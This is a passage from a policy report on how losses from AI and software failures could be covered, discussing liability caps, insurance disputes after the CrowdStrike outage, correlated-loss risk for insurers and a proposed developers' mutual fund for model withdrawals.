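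Developers already cap their liability by contract. Caps make the risk predictable and keep prices down, since few companies would sell a hospital a cheap booking agent if one failure could cost them $500 million. But a cap doesn't reduce the loss, and the hospital may be less able to bear it than the developer. A cap also doesn't bind patients or the pharmacy, who never signed the contract. The EU directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, and British law doesn't let businesses exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

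Insurance can pay for losses above the cap, though not always quickly. United Airlines says seven of its insurers paid their shares of its CrowdStrike losses but an eighth, Homesite, refused to pay $5 million (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). Homesite says others have already fully compensated United (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). Southwest Airlines fought for years over a $10 million policy after a computer failure in 2016. It won an appeal in 2024 and a further ruling in January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

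CrowdStrike's insurance will fully cover the small settlements it has offered some customers, according to the company's *Commitments and Contingencies*. But by the end of April 2026, its other costs from the incident had come to about $196 million after insurance, not including anything it might have to pay Delta.

A bigger problem for insurers is that many customers can suffer the same loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of a wrongful stop that costs 200,000 euros. If the stops are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, or 2 million euros, and will get more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. If a single faulty update causes all the stops, the average is still 2 million euros a year, but the insurer pays 200 million euros in one year out of 100, on average, and nothing in the rest. It would have to hold far more money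 in reserve and charge higher premiums, or exclude faulty updates from the policy.

O'Brien and colleagues suggested a mutual fund, in which developers would pool money to share the losses from withdrawing a model. Unlike a liability shield, the fund would address the commercial pressure that makes a company hesitate to stop a profitable model. It might also pay out faster than a lawsuit.

The fund would have the same problem as insurance, but worse, because only a few companies build the most capable models and one flaw could affect several of them. Careful developers would also subsidise careless ones unless companies with worse incident records contributed more. Competitors would have to agree on which withdrawals deserve payment, which could expose confidential plans and raise antitrust concerns. If the fund paid only developers, the hospital and its patients would receive nothing from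 it. Its rules could require developers to compensate customers and any injured third parties before recovering their own lost sales.
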